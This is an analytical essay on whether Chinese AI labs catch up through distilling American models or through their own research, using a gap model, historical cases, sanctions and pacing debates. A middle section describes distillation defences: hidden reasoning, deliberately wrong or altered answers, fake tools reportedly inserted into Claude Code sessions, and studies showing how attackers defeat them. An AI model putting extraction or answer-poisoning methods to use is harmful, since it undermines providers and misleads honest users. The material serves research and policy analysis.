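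At the end of 1967, the Soviet leadership decided to base much of its computer industry on IBM's System/360, a range of compatible machines introduced in 1964. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) describes how the state then abandoned much of its computer scientists' original work and reverse-engineered Western models instead.

Some of the original work was very good. The BESM-6, a Soviet supercomputer of the same period, outperformed all but the most powerful Western machines, and even the best of those were only a little over twice as fast, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). It ran at about a million operations a second. The first three copies of IBM's range had target speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000, as Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*.

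This comparison is a little unfair, because the planners cared more about having a family of compatible general-purpose machines than about speed. But the copies didn't close the gap either. Time magazine reported in the 1970s that the latest Soviet computers were ten to twenty times slower than current American ones, and that the most advanced machines in general use were close copies of the 1964 range. Mikhail Sulim, who according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum was the official who named the Soviet project, later said the country had chosen the wrong path.

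In the equation, the decision lowered *n* without raising *a* enough to compensate. Historians disagree about how much damage it did. Cappiello treats it as a turning point. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified archives to show that the gap was already growing before 1967 and that the leadership chose copying because earlier efforts had failed. If they are right, copying was partly a symptom of the Soviet Union's struggle to mass-produce its own designs, and the country might have fallen behind whatever it decided.

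Copying IBM worked much better for some other companies. Kuzminskiy points out that the American company Amdahl also built IBM-compatible machines, and that Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi later licensed IBM's operating systems, which Soviet organisations had failed to do in 1967. Amdahl also had unusual expertise because its founder had been the chief architect of System/360.

South Korea's memory-chip industry shows that a company that starts by copying can overtake the leaders. In 1983 Samsung licensed a design for a 64-kilobit memory chip from the American company Micron, several years after the leaders began making such chips. It hired Korean engineers who had worked at American companies and set up a research team in Silicon Valley alongside its team at home. By the early 1990s it was developing new generations of chips as early as its Japanese rivals, and it became the world's largest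 producer of this type of memory. South Korean companies have led the market for most of the time since.

Several things set Samsung apart from the Soviet planners:

- It invested heavily in its own research while it was still copying, so *n* rose along with *a*.
- It had to win customers abroad from the companies it was imitating, while Soviet factories sold mainly to a captive market.
- It could buy the same manufacturing equipment as its rivals, while Western export controls restricted what the Soviet Union could buy.
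- It knew what to aim for next, because each generation of chips held four times as much as the last. It could therefore start on a new generation before a rival had a finished one to copy.

Chinese AI companies look more like Samsung than the Soviet Union in that they do substantial research of their own and compete fiercely with one another and with American companies. Their access to equipment is closer to the Soviet Union's, although they have far more foreign chips than Soviet engineers had foreign computers. AI's next target is also less clear than Samsung's, which was a larger memory chip. Most people in the field expect more reinforcement learning and larger models to help, but OpenAI's reasoning models had no published specification for a rival to aim at. Samsung's success shows that a follower that copies can still overtake, but Samsung had access to the industry's best equipment.

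### When copying pays for original research

The simple model treats *n* and *a* as independent, but in practice they affect each other. CNAS argues that distillation frees up some of Chinese developers' limited compute, because American companies' chips generate the data. If developers spend that compute on original research, copying also raises *n*.

Copying first and inventing later can make sense. In one version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a country should put all its researchers on copying while the gap is large, then move them all to original work once the gap falls below a certain size. Real laboratories do both at once, since copying and inventing each have diminishing returns. Still, a company that copies a lot today may only be postponing its own research.

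The same link can work in reverse. Suppose that heavier use of American models' answers raises *a* from 0.8 to 1. With *n* at 7, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If the developer spends the compute it saves on research and *n* rises to 9, the gap shrinks to 6. But if its researchers stop working on hard problems because they can get answers elsewhere, and *n* falls to 4, the gap grows to 11 points, which is wider than the original 10. The laboratories that reportedly wait for DeepSeek's next release may be giving up research in a similar way, although they are waiting for a Chinese model.

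A small gap also makes it easier for a follower to overtake with a discovery of its own. Epoch AI lists three ways a company with little compute can improve: innovating faster, replicating others' innovations and using others' models. It considers only the first a way to overtake, but notes that the other two make a later leap easier. In the simple model, a follower 8 points behind needs a sudden gain of more than 8 points to take the lead, and one 16 points behind needs more than 16. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) includes a similar effect in its model of competing firms, where a follower may have to pay more to get around the leader's patented knowledge when it is further behind.

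Moving ahead is even harder if the leader can copy the follower's discoveries. If each point the follower adds to *n* also adds half a point to *g*, raising *n* by 4 raises *g* by 2, so the gap closes by only 2 points. Chinese developers that publish their methods accept some of this loss.

### New methods and dead ends

A leader can also lose its position because it was so good at the previous technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how this can happen even when every company acts sensibly. Experience usually reinforces the leader's advantage. Occasionally, though, a fundamentally new method appears that is better in the long run but at first worse than the old method in experienced hands, so the leader's companies have no reason to switch. A poorer country with lower wages and less experience in the old method can make money from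 the new one immediately, and the new method improves with practice.

Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 10 units a day with the old method, and a beginner anywhere makes 4 with the new one. If wages in the follower country are a third as high, its labour costs per unit with the new method are about 17% lower than the leader's with the old one, even at the start. As its workers gain experience, the follower may eventually overtake the leader. Brezis and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in the eighteenth century, when the Dutch stayed with shipping, banking and trade while the somewhat poorer English moved into cotton spinning.

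They list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging. Reasoning models, the largest recent change of method in AI, met only some of them.

| Condition | Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| The challenger has much lower wage costs | Yes for pay, but the challenger also had far fewer chips |
| Experienced producers find the new method worse at first | No, OpenAI's o1 was better at hard problems from the start |
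| Experience with the old method is of little use | No, developers built reasoning models on their existing language models |
| The new method eventually becomes much better | Yes |

It was the leader, OpenAI, that introduced the new method, and DeepSeek's quick response narrowed the gap only briefly.

The next change might suit a follower better if it made today's experience with language models nearly worthless, because American companies would then lose much of their advantage in know-how. But they would probably keep their advantage in compute, because their chips can train many other kinds of model. The United States also has several leading companies with different research programmes, so one company's reluctance to abandon a successful method wouldn't hold the whole country back.

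Copying prepares a follower poorly for such a change. If the current approach turned out to be a dead end, a follower that had trained on the leader's answers would be stuck too. It could catch up while the leader was stuck, but it would pass the leader only if some of its researchers had been working on a different approach. The Soviet engineers who copied System/360 likewise tied themselves to IBM's design decisions.

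### When AI does the research

The simple model also assumes that *g* and *n* stay constant. AI that helps with AI research could raise both, and the result depends on which rises more. The table starts from the earlier example and supposes that AI doubles the leader's speed.

| What speeds up | *g* | *n* | *a* | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 7 | 1 | 8 points | 6.4 months |
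| Both sides' research doubles | 30 | 14 | 1 | 16 points | 6.4 months |
| Both sides' research and copying double | 30 | 14 | 2 | 8 points | 3.2 months |
| The leader's research doubles, the follower's rises by half | 30 | 10.5 | 1 | 19.5 points | 7.8 months |

If AI doubles the pace of progress for both leader and follower but copying gets no faster, the follower stays the same number of months behind while the gap in ability doubles. AI should make copying somewhat faster, since a model can read papers, reconstruct methods and sort a teacher model's answers. But the follower still has to train its own model, and AI help with research doesn't make its chips any faster.

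The last row looks the most likely, because automated researchers are models running on chips. A company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many of them, and more of the experiments they propose. China's large supply of talented and relatively inexpensive human researchers would count for less. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. It thought the gains were then perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Models have improved considerably since, so the effect is probably larger now.

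Unreleased models give the leader a second advantage. In the months when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview and the public had nothing as good, Anthropic could use it for research, while its Chinese competitors could neither use nor distil it. Something similar may have happened in the summer, because scaling01 presumed in July that Anthropic had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1, which it released around the start of September. Outsiders don't know how much either model sped up Anthropic's research.

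Followers can also use AI to automate some of their research. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. In July, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that scaling01 considers valuable because it makes experiments faster and cheaper. A follower can therefore have a research assistant nearly as good as the leader's released models. But the follower has fewer chips to run copies of that assistant, and it doesn't have the leader's unreleased models.

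If better models speed up research, being ahead can help the leader get further ahead. Suppose every point of lead adds *b* points a year to the leader's advantage in research speed. The gap then settles at (*g* − *n*)/(*a* − *b*). With the original numbers and a *b* of 0.5, it settles at 16 points instead of 8. If *b* reaches 1, the gap never settles and the leader keeps pulling further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes an economic version, in which feedback makes an initial lead compound until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

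Nobody has measured *b*, and the public record up to December 2026 shows no sign that it has overtaken *a*. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by about four months on Britain's newest cyber tests, at the short end of the range the same institute estimated in July. But these tests compare released models, and a compounding lead would appear first in the models that American companies have not released.

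## What happens if access is cut off or the leader slows down

In 2026, American companies and officials made it harder for Chinese developers to use American models, and in September several American AI leaders called for slower frontier development. If most of China's progress comes from extraction, losing access should widen the gap considerably, and an American slowdown should slow China too. If most of it comes from Chinese research, losing access should matter much less, and an American slowdown could let China overtake the United States.

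### Making the answers less useful

The simplest defence is to show customers less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gives them a summary for its reasoning models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). This is a moderate inconvenience to honest users, who will find it harder to see where an answer went wrong without the full reasoning.

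A provider can also alter the answers by rewording them, mixing in wrong ones, or choosing words that a student model learns poorly from. Leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's service silently added made-up tools to the model's instructions in some sessions, presumably so that a model trained on the transcripts would try to use tools that don't exist.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences of these kinds. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 questions, and each defence changed the answers before a Qwen student with 7 billion weights trained on them. Three defences reworded the answers to different degrees. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Two cut long answers short, and one removed the reasoning.

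Most of these defences made hardly any difference. Jiang tested the students on mathematics, short programs and conversation, and in 26 of the 27 results the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached with no defence. With the heaviest rewording, the mathematics score was slightly higher, at 69.4% instead of 67.8%. Making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but did not hurt programming. No honest customer would pay for a model that is deliberately wrong that often.

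Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect. It cut the student's mathematics score to 31.4%, though its programming score held up. That is a concern for American companies, because coding features heavily in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. But Jiang's test used short, self-contained programs, whose code shows most of the steps. An agent that takes a hundred steps to repair software also reasons between steps, so hiding that reasoning might protect more than Jiang's result suggests.

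The experiment has other limits. The student model could follow instructions and write code before training, and no defence can remove abilities a model already has. Part of the fall in its mathematics performance may have come from training on answers without working, which could have taught it to skip the working. Both models were also small and from the same family.

Libon and colleagues argue that such tests mean little unless researchers specify the kind of attacker, including how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the provider's service it can use. They re-examined antidistillation sampling, a defence that shifts the teacher towards words that should raise a student's error. In its favourable range, the defence lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. An attacker only slightly more capable than the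 one in the original test trained a significantly better student.

Libon and colleagues used models of 7 billion weights or fewer and school mathematics problems, so their results don't show how the defence would perform on a frontier model. Their warning about false security still seems right, since companies and governments may rely on a defence that has passed only an easy test. The loss of accuracy is also a problem, because a company that made its best model 20% less accurate to protect its lead would give up much of that lead.

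### Refusing customers and sharing warnings

Providers can also check who their customers are and block those who seem to be collecting training data. This is hard because, as Jiang notes, a request made for distillation looks the same as an ordinary one, so providers look for patterns across many accounts. Fudan University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, so a company that discovers a campaign can warn the others. SC Media reports that the White House also plans to work with the companies to identify distillation campaigns.

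Even accurate checks can block many honest users. Anthropic reported 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the Alibaba case. Suppose a provider has that many among 10 million accounts, and its checks catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 0.5% of the honest accounts (the total and both percentages are invented). The provider would block 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 50,000 honest ones. If companies share their lists, some of those honest customers could lose access to several providers. Requiring identity documents would reduce these errors, but it would also slow sign-ups and give customers less privacy.

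How much these defences would slow China depends on how much distillation contributes to its progress. On the earlier effective-compute estimate, losing distillation completely would add 0.9 months to the lag if it makes Chinese developers' compute 1.2 times as productive, and 3.5 months if it makes that compute twice as productive. Real defences would have a smaller effect, because developers could still use the answers they had already collected and use Chinese models as teachers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

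### Sanctions

Sanctions make distillation riskier without making American models' answers any less useful. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, whose members generally can't receive American technology without a licence, would be "on the table" for companies caught in covert, industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration distinguishes this from small-scale or authorised distillation, which it treats as a normal part of AI development.

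Fedasiuk supports that distinction and wants Washington to punish the fraud instead of the technique. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other American developer.

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a broader bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that broadly supports the bill, objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms. A provider could then change what counts as extraction by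 rewriting its terms. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a policy that also addresses the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

Sanctions could matter even if distillation contributes little. Moonshot's exchanges with Claude would have cost about $2 million at most, and the company's annual revenue was about $300 million. A 5% chance of losing half that revenue is an expected loss of $7.5 million, several times the cost of the exchanges. But if sanctions also cut off chips or customers, a subsequent slowdown would be weak evidence of how much distillation had helped.

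### The June 2026 suspension

The United States briefly ran something like a test of a cutoff in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

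| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The government orders the suspension, and Anthropic disables both models |
| Within a day | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
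| 27 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |
| October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The government cited national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

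If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, withholding a model should delay them by roughly as long as it stays unavailable, at least in the abilities new to that model. If they depend mainly on their own research, it should make little difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because it was announced within a day of the suspension and so must have finished training beforehand. The timing did help Z.ai commercially. aicentral's *Investor and Informant* reports that Z.ai presented the order as evidence that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models.

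Kimi K3 looks more informative because it did well in coding and came out 15 days after Fable 5 returned. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026) records that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

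The suspension makes the strongest form of the accusation harder to believe. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's release, but the public could use Fable 5 on only about 18 of those days. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, said there wasn't enough time to "distill that much data, train a model, and release it in two weeks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Hancock's estimate doesn't count the three days Fable 5 was available in June, but even 18 days would have been only long enough to use its answers in the last stages of training.

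Nathan Lambert also argued in the same article that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its output. Since 27 July, anyone with enough chips has been able to collect as much of that output as they like. His argument is a fair point against the claim that answers alone make a strong model, but few companies have a base model good enough to test that claim properly.

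Otherwise, the suspension was too short and too narrow to show much:

- It lasted 19 days, while a developer might need three months to train a model with a new method. In the gap model with its earlier example numbers, stopping all learning from the leader for 19 days would widen the gap by only about 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in a model's score.
- The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. Chinese developers could still try to collect answers from older Claude models, and from GPT and Gemini.
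- Moonshot could have collected some of Fable 5's answers before 12 June and more after 1 July.
- By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Fable 5 had been available again for more than three months.

A useful experiment would have to cut Chinese developers off from all comparable American models for longer than it takes to train a model, without changing their chip supply. It would also need to measure the same abilities before and after the cutoff, because a Chinese model might keep improving at mathematics through its developer's own RL while falling behind in newer kinds of agent work.

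### If American companies slow down

By December, some researchers were more concerned about what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote in support of "pacing", which would give researchers more time for safety and security work. They argue that if American companies slow down without a deal with China, the current gap between American and Chinese models matters less than what the gap would be during the slowdown.

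Their answer depends on dividing Chinese ability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from Chinese compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, spying, researchers returning from America and the use of American models in research.

In an example with invented numbers, three followers each start 8 points behind a leader that gains 15 points a year. They differ in how much they gain from their own research (*n*) and how fast they absorb the leader's advances (*a*).

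| Follower | *n* | *a* | Leader slows to half speed | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely US-derived | 0 | 1.875 | Settles 4 points behind | Catches up but never passes |
| Mixed | 7 | 1 | Settles 0.5 points behind | Passes after 9 months |
| Mostly home-grown | 11 | 0.5 | Passes after 18 months | Passes after 7 months |

If most of China's progress is derived from US work, a slowdown is fairly safe for the leader, because China runs out of new things to copy. The gap still shrinks, so the leader has less time to respond if something goes wrong. If most of China's progress is home-grown, a leader that slows down could lose its position within a year or two.

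Cutting off access during the slowdown would also affect the two followers very differently. Suppose the leader halves its speed and better security halves *a*. The follower that relies entirely on copying stays 8 points behind instead of closing to 4. The mostly home-grown one still overtakes the leader, after 22 months instead of 18. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and seems comparatively fixable. That is a good reason to work on it first, but doing so would protect a slower leader only if distillation does contribute a lot.

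Their US-derived category also groups distillation with smuggled chips, although the two would be affected differently if American models stopped improving. Distillation would give the follower less, while smuggled chips would keep arriving and would be just as useful for Chinese developers' own research. A China that depended mostly on smuggled chips would therefore behave more like the home-grown follower, even though its progress was US-derived.

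David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to Kimi K3 by warning against rules that slow American companies. He argued that other countries wouldn't follow these rules and that the United States would lose the race by burdening itself with them (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). His warning is strongest if China can advance without American models. Officials who believe China's progress comes mainly from extracting capabilities from those models have less reason to fear slowing American companies, provided the companies also protect their models.

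*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can safely slow down because its real advantage is compute, of which Parrack estimates it has about nine times as much as China. He would limit the compute companies use for research but let them keep deploying AI. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and, at equal ability, does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29% of its compute. With twice its rival's compute, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast.

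Parrack also argues that pacing may cause less delay than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. But he assumes from the start that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds, and his argument depends on the compute advantage lasting. He calls the American research lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can distil the models or steal the weights and methods, and says the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state. If he is right, American companies need better security before they can safely slow down much.

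### Forecasts and what they assume

| Date (2026) | Who | Forecast or estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | China is 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities | An estimate of the position then |
| July | scaling01 | Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's ECI score around 7 March 2027 | Past trends continue |
| August | Fedasiuk | Ending distillation campaigns slows China but doesn't stop it | Chinese laboratories keep doing serious research |
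| November | Moonshot | Major releases take a year or more instead of six months | It loses all overseas compute |
| November | Ahmed | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | Pressure from chip controls and the distillation crackdown |

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate alongside Kimi K3's release ten weeks later. Kimi K3 did not really disprove the estimate, because the model was far weaker at cyberattacks than at coding. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, which overlaps with the lower end of Amodei's range.

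Recent rankings are weaker evidence for the more pessimistic forecasts for China than they seem, because the index behind them changed. On 6 December, TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47 and ranked twelfth. The article suggests that American companies' efforts to limit the spread of their models' abilities are forcing Chinese developers to rely more on their own research. But Kimi had ranked fourth until Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests to the index in late October, and tighter access can't explain why the same model fell when the test changed.

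The next few months probably won't settle the matter either. Data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need licences by 17 February 2027, and American companies are tightening access to their models at the same time. If the gap reaches nine months, supporters of each policy will be able to claim credit. Comparing companies might help a little. The best test of distillation would be a laboratory that kept its chips but lost access to answers from American models, if outsiders could confirm both.
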